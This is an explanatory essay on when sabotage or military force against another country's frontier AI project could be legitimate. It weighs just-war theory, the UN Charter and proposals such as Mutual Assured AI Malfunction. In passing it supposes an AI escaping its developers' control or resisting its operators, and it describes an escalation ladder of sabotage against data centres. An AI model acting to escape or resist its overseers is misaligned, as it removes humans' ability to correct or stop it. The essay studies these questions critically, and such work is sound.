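# When could force or sabotage against another country's frontier AI project be legitimate?

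## What is preventive coercion, and what rules govern it now?

Preventive coercion is one state's use of threats, sabotage or force to stop a harm it expects another state to cause. Governments have used it mainly against nuclear programmes. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a suspected Syrian one in 2007, and American aircraft joined Israel in bombing Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Some strategists and AI safety researchers now argue that states should be ready to treat certain AI projects the same way.

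Suppose intelligence officers in state A learn that a company in state B is about to train an AI system more capable than any that exists. Scientists in A think the run could end in loss of control, meaning that the system would act against its developers' intentions in ways they could not stop, and that the damage would spread beyond B's borders. The company and B's government disagree, and B has not signed any treaty that limits such training. A's government considers stopping the run.

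Preventive coercion is an option because a frontier AI project, an effort to train or run AI systems at or beyond the most capable level reached so far, has a physical location. Training occupies many thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. According to *AI data centers*, a database kept by the research group Epoch AI, the warehouses that hold these chips use as much power as small cities, and the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years. Epoch AI tracks them through satellite images and building permits, which foreign governments can also read. In August 2024 the largest site had the computing capacity of about 80,000 Nvidia H100 chips. By June 2025 the largest had the capacity of 300,000, and Epoch AI estimates that the record doubles every seven months.

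Buildings like these are hard to hide or defend. Hall (2026), in *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets*, reports attacks on data centres in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine. Amazon's centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain were still offline in September, months after Iran hit them, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). Epoch AI cautions that a whole data centre does not necessarily serve one training run. If A attacked the run, it might therefore also wreck the work of unrelated customers.

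### Prevention and pre-emption

Lawyers and philosophers call force pre-emptive when it is used against an attack that is about to begin, and preventive when it is used against a harm that is neither under way nor imminent. In *Preventive War*, the political scientist Jack Levy defines preventive war as a strategy of using military force to forestall an adverse shift in the distribution of power between two states. A state that pre-empts does not want war but feels it has no choice, whereas a state that wages preventive war wants war in the short term because it expects to fight on worse terms if it waits. Levy notes that a limited shift in power is most likely to provoke a strike when the rival is about to cross an important military threshold, and the nuclear threshold is the clearest example.

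Levy's definition fits only one of the fears about AI. Suppose A worries that B will reach superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and will use it to dominate everyone else. A then fears the kind of shift in power that Levy describes. If B instead lost control of its AI, B would be among the victims and would gain no power. In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane define prevention more widely, as military action in anticipation of harmful actions that are neither presently occurring nor imminent. But the word "actions" suggests a wrongdoer, and an AI accident might not have one. To cover loss of control, the definition would have to include harms that nobody intends.

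The usual test of imminence comes from a raid in 1837, when Canadian militiamen crossed into the United States and burned the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that had carried volunteers and supplies to rebels against British rule. In the diplomatic letters that followed, the American side set the standard that lawyers still quote. A state may strike first only when its need to defend itself is "instant" and "overwhelming", when it has no other means of defense, and when it has "no moment for deliberation". Modern usage is a little looser. Buchanan and Keohane observe that people usually call an attack imminent when an enemy has mobilized its forces with apparently aggressive intent, even if it has not yet attacked. A's case meets neither standard, because A has time to commission studies of the training run and the company in B has not mobilized any forces.

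### From export controls to air strikes

A's options can be ranked roughly by severity. The mildest are sanctions and export controls, in which A refuses to sell B advanced chips or penalizes the firms that do. Threats come next, followed by covert sabotage, in which agents or suppliers secretly damage equipment or work, and cyberattack, which does similar damage through computer networks. Air and missile strikes are the most severe because they destroy buildings and may kill the people inside. Levy counts covert action among the alternatives to preventive war, which is why "preventive coercion" has to be a wider term than "preventive force".

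The law does not follow the order of this ladder. Cutting economic relations may cost B billions, but the Charter of the United Nations lists it among measures that involve no armed force. A public threat to bomb hurts nobody, yet it falls under the same prohibition as the bombing. In *The Ethics of Preventive War*, a collection edited by Chatterjee, the legal scholar Richard Falk argues that the Charter bans the threat of force together with its use, and that states have paid almost no attention to the ban on threats. This matters for AI because one prominent proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), relies on the threat that rivals will sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance to deter such bids.

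The law is least settled on sabotage and cyberattack. The UN Charter dates from 1945 and has no provision on computer networks, so lawyers commonly ask whether a cyberattack's effects are comparable to those of a physical attack. An intrusion that ruins machinery may therefore count as force, while one that only slows the work may not. Covert interference that falls short of force can still breach the separate rule against intervening in another state's affairs.

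### The just-war criteria

Just-war theory is the main tradition of moral thought about when and how to fight. Its modern form has six criteria for resorting to force:

- Just cause: a wrong or threat exists of a kind that can justify war, with defence against attack as the standard example.
- Right authority: the person or body that decides on war has the standing to do so.
- Right intention: those who fight aim at the just cause and do not use it as a pretext.
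- Last resort: no peaceful measure has a reasonable chance of working.
- Prospect of success: force is reasonably likely to achieve the aim.
- Proportionality: the harm of the war as a whole is not excessive for the good it secures.

Two further criteria apply to conduct once fighting has begun:

- Distinction: attackers aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians.
- Proportionality in attack: the expected harm to civilians is not excessive for the military advantage of that particular attack.

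George Lucas, another contributor to Chatterjee's collection, points out that the classical writers never stated these conditions uniformly and left open whether anything besides self-defence could be a just cause. Most writers do accept, however, that prevention must meet a higher standard than pre-emption. Chatterjee gives three reasons. A state is more likely to misjudge how grave or probable a distant danger is, non-combatants may suffer more, and a permissive rule would encourage wars started out of baseless fear or on false pretences.

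A high-level panel reporting to the United Nations (2004) drew up a similar list for the Security Council, the UN body of fifteen states that can authorize force. The panel's five tests were seriousness of threat, proper purpose, last resort, proportional means and balance of consequences. The list omits right authority because the panel was advising the Council and treated its authority as settled.

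### What the law permits

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids member states to threaten or use force against another state's "territorial integrity or political independence". There are two accepted exceptions, and Terry Gill, an emeritus professor of military law, says firmly in the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025) that there are no others.

One exception is self-defence. Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs". The state must immediately report its actions to the Security Council, and the right lasts only until the Council has taken the measures needed to keep the peace. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) stresses that the burden of justification falls on the state that uses force.

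Lawyers disagree about how early this right begins. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic, whose analysis Middle East Eye summarizes, describes three readings. On the strictest, a state may respond only after an attack. On the middle one, it may also act against an imminent attack. Some lawyers count an attack as imminent, even if it is not close in time, when the attacker has the intent and the capability and this is the last opportunity to stop it. The most permissive reading allows force against threats that have yet to form, and Milanovic considers it unlawful. Gill agrees that only a handful of states and experts hold it. A dissenting article, the Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law*, defends Israel's 2025 strikes, but on the ground that an Iranian attack was imminent. The American government took the same line after attacking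 Iran in February 2026, when it wrote to the Security Council that the threat was imminent in light of decades of Iranian conduct. Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026), whose author once helped to draft such letters, finds the argument unconvincing and adds that the United States has never adopted a doctrine of preventive self-defence. In 1981 it joined the Council in condemning Israel's strike on the Iraqi reactor, on the ground that the mere capacity to destroy another state is not enough to justify force.

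Even the broad version of imminence does little to support state A's case, because it requires an attacker who intends to attack, and the company in B intends to build a product. If A is right about the danger, B is reckless, but recklessness is hard to describe as an armed attack.

The other exception, authorization by the Security Council, gives A more room, at least on paper. Under Article 39 the Council decides whether there is a "threat to the peace", a far broader phrase than "armed attack". Article 40 lets it call for provisional measures while it considers the matter, which could include asking B to suspend the training run. Article 41 covers measures short of armed force, such as cutting trade and communications. If those are inadequate, Article 42 allows action by air, sea or land. The UN panel concluded that these powers cover distant and latent threats as well as present ones,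 and even failures to act. It advised a state that feared such a threat to bring its arguments and evidence to the Council. If the Council refused to act, the panel reasoned, there would by definition be time to try persuasion, negotiation, deterrence and containment, and to return to the military option later. That reasoning assumes the threat will develop slowly and visibly, which A's scientists doubt.

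Article 27 is a bigger obstacle. A decision to use force needs nine of the fifteen votes and the agreement of all five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. A state that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council is recommending a peaceful settlement, but not when it is deciding on force, so a permanent member can veto action against itself. Most of the facilities that Epoch AI tracks are in the United States, whose main competitor is China. The Council can therefore authorize force against the projects most likely to cause alarm only if the target's own government does not veto it.

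### Being right and being entitled

Suppose that A's scientists are correct, and that one strike would kill a few people but avert a catastrophe. The strike might then be justified, in the sense that good enough reasons support it, but whether A had the right to decide on it is a separate question. Legitimacy here means the right to decide and act in a matter, as distinct from being correct about it. A court has that right even when it convicts an innocent person after a fair trial, and a vigilante lacks it even when the man he shoots is a murderer. The UN panel called its five tests "criteria of legitimacy", but it meant that a decision rests on solid evidence and right reasons, so a state could pass all five and still have no right to be the judge.

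At Nuremberg, Germany argued that it had invaded Norway in 1940 to forestall an Allied landing, and that it alone could decide whether such preventive action was necessary. According to the United Nations' historical review of the law of aggression, the Tribunal rejected both claims. It applied the *Caroline* standard and found that the invasion might at most have prevented an Allied occupation at some future date. It also held that a claim of self-defence must ultimately be open to investigation and adjudication if international law is ever to be enforced. The second holding does not depend on the first, so if an Allied landing had been hours away, Germany would have had a good defence but would still have had to prove it to others.

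The philosopher Michael Blake, also in Chatterjee's collection, doubts that legal approval gives a state its moral authority to fight. He thinks a preventive war can be morally justifiable before any institution has approved it. But he thinks a law against waging one unilaterally can still be sound, because it requires each state to present its case to an impartial international community. Institutions have a more modest role on this view, but A still owes others the evidence.

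A would have a lot to justify in the AI case, because it is unlikely to be a neutral party. The states best able to detect and stop a rival's project are mostly running projects of their own, so a strike that protected the world would also protect A's lead. Outsiders could not easily tell which motive was behind the strike, and perhaps A's own officials could not either. B would have no reason to give A the benefit of the doubt. A missile strike would also be an armed attack in the plain sense of Article 51, which would give B the right of self-defence.

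The hard objection is that a veto can block the Council when the danger is real, and a state that respects the limits of its authority may then fail to prevent the catastrophe. Buchanan and Keohane respond by proposing better procedures, with prior authorization, later impartial review and penalties for being wrong. Gill stays closer to existing practice. He allows that some uses of force may be "excusable if not lawful", including the American naval quarantine of Cuba in 1962 and NATO's Kosovo campaign in 1999. He argues that in those cases there was virtually no chance of a negotiated settlement, and the states involved used no more force than the emergency required. But this kind of excuse affects how harshly other states judge an act afterward, and doesn't give anyone permission beforehand.

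## Who proposes force against AI projects, and why?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), brought the idea of using force against AI projects to a wide audience in March 2023 with an essay in *Time* magazine, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. He believed that if anyone built an AI much smarter than humans under anything like current conditions, everyone on Earth would probably die. He called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would shut down the largest clusters of AI chips, track every AI chip sold, and agree to keep the work from moving abroad.

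Yudkowsky proposed using force to enforce the ban. If intelligence agencies found that a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, he wrote, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He argued that they should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the ban, and that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. The air strikes would come after a group of states had agreed to limits, and the attacking states would have stopped their own large runs. Yudkowsky also wanted governments to avoid any talk of competing national interests, because the catastrophe he feared would kill the attackers' citizens along with everyone else's. He did not explain why an agreement should bind a country that had refused to join it. The draft treaty MIRI has since published has the same problem.

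### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) published *Superintelligence Strategy*. Their argument starts from what frightened states would do on their own, so it does not depend on an agreement between them.

Suppose state B is close to building superintelligence. If B keeps control of it, B might develop weapons that no rival can match, and might even find a way around other countries' nuclear deterrents. If B loses control, the AI threatens everyone. Either way, other states fear for their survival, and B cannot reassure them, because no promise B makes today would bind it once it had overwhelming power. They will therefore threaten to disable the project, and B, expecting this, has a reason not to try. Hendrycks, Schmidt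 and Wang named this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Mutual Assured Destruction of the nuclear age.

They listed the possible responses in rising order of severity. A worried state begins with espionage to learn what its rival is building, then uses covert sabotage to disrupt training without an obvious culprit. If that is not enough, it moves to overt cyberattacks and then to strikes on data centres, though the three thought strikes would probably be unnecessary. The most severe responses are threats against targets unrelated to AI and the ordinary routes to war between great powers.

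They also proposed ways to keep this from escalating into war. Rivals should explain the steps of the escalation ladder to each other in advance, so that a government that discovers a cyberattack does not mistake it for the start of a general war. They should build large data centres in remote places, where a strike would kill fewer people. They should disclose enough about their projects for others to tell an ordinary commercial service from a bid for dominance.

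Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang present MAIM as a condition that states are already approaching, and do not call for attacks. But in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that they defended two separate claims. Delaney calls the first descriptive MAIM, a forecast that threats of sabotage will keep the United States from building superintelligence alone. The second is normative MAIM, the view that a slow, joint advance under continued threat is the safest likely path, so well-meaning people should try to bring it about. Delaney estimates a chance of about 70% that China would expect near-total loss of power if only the United States had superintelligence. Given that, Delaney puts the chance that China attacks effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months at 60%, and given both, the chance that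 the United States backs down rather than risk a world war at 60%. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that the forecast is right.

Within months, Hendrycks made a firmer claim about what states may do, which went well beyond describing what they will do. That September, he and Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center for AI Safety, answered critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025). Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, had called threats to sabotage AI projects unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that this mistakes self-defence for aggression, since the coercive party is the state that seeks total dominance. They wrote that other states could regard the pursuit of such dominance as an act of war, and that a threat of sabotage can be a proportionate response. In their view, disruption "would clearly be warranted"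 if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were designing the next generation of AI without human involvement. By their account, most frontier AI companies plan to automate research in this way.

Hendrycks and Khoja's case depends heavily on the word "imminent". Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, but they stress that MAIM does not. Under MAIM, a state disrupts a project as soon as it perceives an imminent threat to its survival. They compare this with American action against Iran's nuclear programme, which they call pre-emption. Yet when a critic objects that AI could improve too fast for anyone to respond, they reply that most projections put the climb to superintelligence at months to years, which leaves rivals plenty of time. A threat that leaves months for a response does not meet the *Caroline* standard, so they are mostly defending prevention, not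 pre-emption.

Hendrycks and Khoja's treatment of security measures is also a weak point. They advise states not to harden their AI projects against sabotage in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation. If a rival does so anyway and dismisses demands for transparency and negotiation, they think other states will have ample confirmation of its belligerent intentions and could justifiably consider further steps. But a company has ordinary reasons to protect its servers, such as the risk of theft, and a government that has just suffered a cyberattack has even more reason to protect its own. If the attacker treats these defences as proof of guilt, its first attack helps to produce the evidence it uses to justify further steps. A refusal to negotiate is better evidence, provided that the attacker offered terms it would accept itself.

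### The CNAS report and its headlines

Delaney usually imagines China as the attacker and the United States as the target. Jacob Stokes, who was a national security official under President Obama, reverses the roles. He now helps lead research on Indo-Pacific security at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and wrote its *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at a human level on a wide variety of tasks, a lower bar than superintelligence. Stokes asks how AGI would affect competition between the United States and China if it were imminent or already existed. He does not forecast when it will arrive.

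Stokes ends with nine recommendations to American policymakers, including setting up diplomatic channels on AI with allies and with China, keeping American technology out of China's AI development, and finding better ways to track how close anyone is to AGI. The fifth is to rehearse, in a scenario exercise, when and how Washington might intervene against a Chinese AGI project. RAND runs a series of such exercises, and *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the format. Participants receive an invented national crisis and discuss its implications, led by someone playing the National Security Advisor. Nobody orders an attack, and a group could conclude that no strike would ever be worth the risk.

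Some of the coverage was stronger than Stokes's proposal. The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026) kept the word "consider". Wilkins's *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (2026) also kept it, but opened by describing the idea as simply bombing the data centres. Collins's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (2026) dropped it and turned the proposal into an instruction.

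Stokes does discuss strikes in the report, including strikes before China has AGI, and says the government should weigh the danger that they would lead to general war. Wilkins quotes a passage in which Stokes writes that a "laggard state" could sabotage the leader's systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and suggests that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. The French site Developpez.com, in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes the warning that strikes would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to end in war. At an online event on 3 September, Stokes added that the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such action. "Consider" is therefore a fair summary of Stokes's position, and "bomb" is not. But Stokes is asking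 for more than discussion, since working out what evidence would justify a strike is the start of planning one.

观察者网 (Guancha) gave Chinese readers the harsher version in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), reporting that an American think tank had proposed attacking Chinese data centres. It carried the criticism that the proposal used a technology that does not yet exist to justify attacking civilian infrastructure. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, objected on similar grounds and warned of a shooting war between two nuclear powers. A Chinese official who saw only this coverage could reasonably mistake a planning exercise for a threat. That risk supports Hendrycks and Khoja's call for rivals to discuss their red lines directly.

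Stokes also weakens the case for intervening. He argues that building AGI would not automatically make a state dominant, because the state would still have to turn the technology into wealth, power and influence, and might fail to do so. He thinks AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide AI work in China as it does in Silicon Valley, and might never do so. If he is right on both points, the United States would risk war by intervening to stop a programme whose aims are unclear and whose success might change less than people fear.

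### Two motives

These proposals give two reasons for using force, which are to avert a catastrophe that would fall on everyone and to deny a rival an advantage. Yudkowsky appeals only to the first. Hendrycks and Khoja appeal to both. They say that allies as well as enemies would have reason to fear a project that might slip out of control, but they also defend the threat of sabotage as a way to maintain "some balance of power". Stokes lists loss of control among five ways AGI could affect the rivalry between the United States and China, but the exercise Stokes recommends is about stopping China in particular. Stokes also advises Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China builds it first, though a government that expected the system to escape its makers' control would have little reason to want its own copy.

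Preventing loss of control and staying ahead can both be reasons for the same air strike, but they justify it to different people. Buchanan and Keohane base their account of preventive force on a cosmopolitan argument, which gives equal weight to every person, whatever their nationality. Loss of control fits such an argument well, because state A can tell the people of state B that the training run endangers them too, and that A would stop a similar run at home or in an allied country for the same reason. If A wants to stay ahead, it has no comparable justification to offer them, because its gain is their loss and B could give the same reason for bombing A.

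The argument from fear of a rival is stronger when it includes the danger to other countries. If B used superintelligence to subjugate the rest of the world, the victims would include people in dozens of countries with no stake in the contest between A and B. Preventing that can be a cosmopolitan aim, but only if A is also trying to prevent its own domination of everyone else. If A destroyed B's project and continued its own, other countries would have to fear A instead of B.

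Governments will usually have both motives. The criterion of right intention rules out pretexts, but few writers demand that a government have no other reason to act. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the philosopher Michael Walzer discusses India's 1971 invasion of East Pakistan, which stopped a campaign of mass killing and also split Pakistan, India's main enemy, in two. Walzer still counts it as a humanitarian intervention, because India's motives converged on what the Bengalis were asking for and because Indian troops left quickly. He thinks mixed motives are a reason to look closely at an intervention but do not condemn it by themselves.

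Under that approach, outsiders can check whether the just cause is enough to explain A's actions and whether A stays within the limits that cause sets. A government moved by fear of catastrophe would offer B a mutual halt before attacking, accept inspection of its own laboratories, and stop its attack once the dangerous run had stopped. If it used the delay to pull ahead, or went on to damage harmless parts of B's AI industry, the catastrophe would look like a pretext even if the danger had been real. Delaney reaches a similar conclusion on strategic grounds alone. If China attacked American projects while racing ahead with its own, the United States would probably escalate, but a China frightened enough to attack would probably also accept limits on itself in return for an American slowdown.

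To judge whether MAIM would be good, Delaney compares a nuclear war, a slowdown that leads to a future shared between China and the United States, and a future the United States dominates. How these rank depends partly on how bad one thinks it would be for China to control a large part of the future. Someone who cares about the whole world but dreads that outcome might sincerely describe an American lead as the safest result for humanity. A's sincerity therefore proves little, and its willingness to accept the same limits counts for more.

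### How likely is a preventive war?

Who is likely to attack also depends on which of the two motives applies. In the working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash asked whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI or to deny them to rivals. They left aside whether AGI is technically near and considered what would follow politically if it were. They built a framework of the variables that shape the risk of preventive war, applied it to AGI, and worked through three scenarios in which pressure to attack could lead to war.

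The paper builds on earlier work about shifts in power, including Levy's. The central difficulty in that literature is that a rising state cannot credibly commit to behaving well once it is strong, so its rival may prefer to fight now. Scholars usually consider how large a shift the rival expects, how sure it is that the shift is coming, what it would lose by attacking, and whether an attack would prevent the shift or only delay it. AGI could make the expected shift enormous. It also makes the other factors hard to estimate, since nobody has seen how AGI affects a balance of power.

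Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low, and that preventive war is more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than as an attempt to prevent one. A plausible reason is that a state trying to prevent a monopoly has to attack a strong rival based on a forecast, while a state that already has AGI knows what the technology is worth and may be able to use it to make an attack easier.

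Low odds of war are compatible with a good deal of preventive coercion, so their estimate does not contradict the MAIM prediction that rivals will act. Delaney's first two figures imply a chance of about 42% that attacks of some kind would set American AI back by six months or more, and those attacks include sabotage and cyberattack, which need not start a war.

The finding about monopolies is more troubling for defenders of such force. The state most likely to start a preventive war over AI would be one that already had AGI and wanted to keep others from getting it. If it justified the war by the risk of losing control of AI, it would be citing a risk it had already taken itself. Unless its own system had proved safe in a way that its rivals' systems could not, its obvious motive would be to keep its lead.

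Burdette and Demelash later revised the paper as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, which describes the framework as covering pressures for "preventive military action", a wider term than war. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, discussed the revision in his newsletter, Import AI. He takes it to mean that the race makes war more likely if leaders believe in powerful AI, which leaves people who advise governments with an uncomfortable choice. Warning leaders about the technology might push them towards an attack, while keeping quiet would leave them unprepared. But the effect of a warning depends on what leaders come to believe. Leaders who think AI could escape everyone's control have a reason to halt their own projects as well as their rivals', while those who think it will hand supremacy to whoever builds it first have a reason to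 attack and to keep building.

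## Can a future catastrophe be a just cause before any attack is imminent?

A government can sincerely fear that a rival will lose control of its AI and still lack a just cause for attacking, because just cause depends on what the target has done or threatens to do. Some early just-war writers set a strict standard. As the philosopher Jeff McMahan notes in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, the Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria argued in 1539 that a prince has no more authority over foreigners than over his own subjects, and may not draw the sword against his subjects unless they have done some wrong. He concluded that the only just cause for war is harm already inflicted.

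Most modern writers allow pre-emption, an attack on an army that is ready to invade, but reject preventive war, which is meant to remove a distant danger. Walzer's reason is that preventive war kills soldiers who are doing nothing threatening and might never threaten anyone, whereas pre-emption kills soldiers who are already serving an aggressor's purpose.

### Walzer's sufficient threat

Walzer nevertheless thinks the *Caroline* standard is too strict. He would let a state strike first when it faces a "sufficient threat", meaning that the enemy has shown an intent to injure, it is preparing actively enough to make that intent dangerous, and waiting would greatly increase the risk.

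Walzer's example is the Six Day War of 1967. In May, Egypt massed troops in the Sinai, expelled a United Nations force and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. President Nasser announced that if war came, Egypt would aim to destroy Israel. Walzer thinks Egypt probably did not mean to attack first. But it could keep its regular troops on the border indefinitely, while Israel relied on reservists who could not stay in uniform for long. Israel struck on 5 June, and Walzer considers its attack legitimate although no Egyptian attack was imminent.

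State A could arguably meet two of the three parts of Walzer's test. The company in B is preparing its training run, and waiting is dangerous if the run could produce an AI that nobody can stop. But the test also requires an intent to injure, which the company lacks, so A fails it however large the danger is. A would have a better case if it feared conquest and B's leaders had announced that they would use superintelligence to subjugate other countries. It would not be enough that B was trying to get ahead, because Walzer does not count ordinary arms-race preparations as a threat unless they break a formal or tacit limit, and B has accepted no limit on AI.

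### The argument from timing

Buchanan and Keohane start from the rights of the people a catastrophe would harm. Their argument in *The Preventive Use of Force* can be set out in five steps:

1. Everyone's basic human rights matter, though a government may give its own citizens limited priority.
2. Force is sometimes permissible to stop massive violations of these rights that are under way.
3. The reason it is permissible is that it protects the victims, and the date on which the violations begin makes no difference in itself.
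4. Sometimes people are planning a wrongful act that would cause sudden and massive violations, and waiting would make it much harder to stop them.
5. Force is therefore sometimes permissible before the violations have begun or become imminent.

Buchanan and Keohane treat this conclusion as provisional, and they add their scheme of authorization and review to guard against error and abuse. They also notice that the argument seems to make prevention obligatory as well as permissible, but they leave that question aside.

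Pacifists reject the second step, but most other people accept it, so the argument depends mainly on the claim about timing. A case in Lango's *Preventive Wars, Just War Principles, and the United Nations* (2005) supports that claim. UN peacekeepers were in Rwanda for several months before the genocide began in April 1994, but their rules let them use force only in self-defence. Lango suggests that with wider powers they might have seized some of the machetes that were arriving in unusually large numbers. If soldiers may fight the killers in April, it is hard to see why they may not take away the killers' weapons in March. This is an easy case, though, because seizing machetes does much less harm than bombing.

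McMahan offers a harder case. A man learns that an illness will paralyse him in about a week, then finds his enemy's diary, which contains a detailed plan to kill him while he is helpless. The police think he is deluded, and only one hospital can keep him alive. If killing the enemy first is the only way to survive, McMahan thinks it is justified, even though the attack is days away. The law normally requires an attack to be imminent because the police can deal with a distant threat and because the attacker may change his mind. Neither reason makes nearness in time important in itself. States have no police to call. Even a man who is already attacking may repent or fall ill, so an attack in progress is only very good evidence that harm will follow.

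Waiting for stronger evidence can also make a threat harder to stop. Buchanan and Keohane point out that Britain and France had better reason to regard Germany as a threat in 1939 than in 1936, but by then Germany was harder to stop.

Buchanan and Keohane argue that people can become legitimate targets of force before they do the harm they plan. They appeal to the law of conspiracy, under which courts punish people for planning a crime they have not yet carried out. According to Banta's *Grasping neither war nor peace* (2018), Buchanan later held more generally that preventive war can count as self-defence when aimed at those "wrongfully imposing a dire risk". People who plan a massacre already wrong their intended victims by putting them in danger, even if the killing is months away. Buchanan contrasts such a war with force used to protect a favourable balance of power.

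### Lee's objection

The philosopher Steven Lee (2005) argues in *A Moral Critique of the Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal* that anyone who defends preventive force must show how the target state can be liable to attack when its aggression is only expected, and that Buchanan and Keohane fail to do so. People carrying out a massacre have lost their right not to be attacked because of what they are doing. If that is part of why force against them is permissible, Buchanan and Keohane cannot simply extend that permission to an earlier time, when the same people may have done nothing.

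Lee develops the point in a later chapter, *Preventive Intervention* (2007), where he proposes replacing the idea of an imminent attack with that of an incipient one, meaning an attack that has begun but has not yet landed. He thinks the law of conspiracy supports him, because it punishes people only if they have taken some step to carry out their intention. He rejects the reply that this step matters only as evidence of the intention, because people can control themselves and change their minds, and he thinks the law should give them the chance to.

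Prediction alone does not make someone liable, however accurate it is. In an example from McMahan, doctors find that a five-year-old boy has a combination of genes whose carriers have a more than 99% chance of becoming serial killers. McMahan allows that it might be permissible to keep the boy away from other people for life. But this would be a quarantine, not a punishment, and it would wrong him, so society would owe him compensation.

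Buchanan and Keohane replied to Lee in *Justifying Preventive Force* (2005), arguing that preventive force could be justified if an appropriate institutional process led to the decision. Banta also cites the reply for the claim that accountability would help keep a preventive war proportionate, even one that topples a regime. Both claims may be true without answering Lee. A good process makes mistakes less likely and limits the damage, but it does not show that the target has lost any rights, just as a fair trial does not entitle a court to jail someone for a crime he has not begun.

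Buchanan's idea of wrongful risk is a better answer because it rests on something the target has already done. McMahan develops a version for states. In his clearest cases, the target has committed an offence that could itself justify some use of force and that also makes a later unjust attack more likely. If Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction in 2003, as the American government wrongly claimed, it would have broken the ceasefire that ended the 1991 Gulf War. That breach alone would not have justified a war, but together with the danger it might have.

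This still leaves open what makes a risk wrongful when the target has broken no agreement, as in B's case. It also does not explain why a state may attack soldiers who know nothing of their leaders' plans. Banta reports that Buchanan calls such people "innocent obstacles" and holds that soldiers among them may be attacked. But if they are innocent, they have not lost their rights, and attacking them needs some other justification.

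Winx (2007) makes a different objection, that Buchanan overlooks the imminence rule's role as a legal rule in a society of equal states. If Winx is right, the rule could be worth keeping even if timing is morally unimportant. Other governments can often check whether an army has mobilized, whereas a rule about wrongful risk would require them to judge one another's conduct.

### When nobody means any harm

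Buchanan and Keohane wrote with terrorists and hostile states in mind. If an AI company causes a catastrophe by accident, nobody has planned a wrong of the kind their fourth step describes. This does not affect their claim about timing, since an accident next year would be as bad as one tomorrow. Their claim about rights is harder to apply, because an accident that nobody could have foreseen violates nobody's rights, even if it kills as many people as a war. To describe the danger from B as a future violation of rights, A would have to show that the developers knew of the risk or should have known.

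The comparison with conspiracy fails because the company's employees have agreed to build a product, not to commit a crime. Drunk driving is a better comparison. A drunk driver usually wants to get home safely, but the law still punishes him for endangering other people without a good reason. If the company is like the drunk driver, it is already wrongfully imposing a risk, and Buchanan's answer to Lee holds even if the company has no hostile intent.

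Lango makes a similar change to Walzer's test. American criminal lawyers distinguish harm caused purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently, and Lango argues that a threat of any of these kinds, not only a purposeful one, can count as grounds for a first strike if the danger is extreme. Lango also argues that a state's territory is violated when a plague escapes into it from another state's biological weapons programme or when fallout from a nuclear weapon drifts across the border, as it is when a foreign army invades. This would cover an AI that escaped from B and did comparable damage in A.

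In Lango's view, only the Security Council could authorize the force, and a state could not exempt its own weapons from the danger. Lango supposes, for example, that each state with biological weapons has a 1% chance of accidentally causing a plague. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 10% with ten such states and about 26% with thirty. If A has its own frontier AI project, that project adds to the total risk in the same way as B's.

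Lee's position is also less restrictive for A than it first seems. Lee accepts that people may defend themselves against a blameless attacker, because the attacker is still causing the harm. So Lee's main objection to preventive force is that the harm has not yet begun, and a lack of evil intent does not settle the matter. A could argue that the harmful process was under way if an AI system had already started to resist its operators, but not if a data centre was only half built.

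Suppose a nuclear reactor in country B, close to the border with country A, is losing its cooling. Engineers in both countries expect a large release of radiation within days, and B refuses all help. Most people would probably say that A had a just cause to send a team across the border to restore the cooling, even though nobody in B wishes A any harm, because the failure is already under way, engineers understand it, and the intervention would deal with the hazard itself. Bombing the reactor would be different, since it could cause the release that A wanted to prevent. A well-run reactor on the same site would give A no just cause, although it too carries some risk.

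Now suppose B has a laboratory that makes a virus more contagious to develop vaccines. An escape could kill far more people than the reactor could, and in every country. But nothing has gone wrong yet, experts disagree about the odds, and people in A might benefit from the vaccines. A could reasonably demand inspections and agreed safety standards. Force would be much harder to justify, unless the laboratory had already leaked and B insisted on continuing without better precautions.

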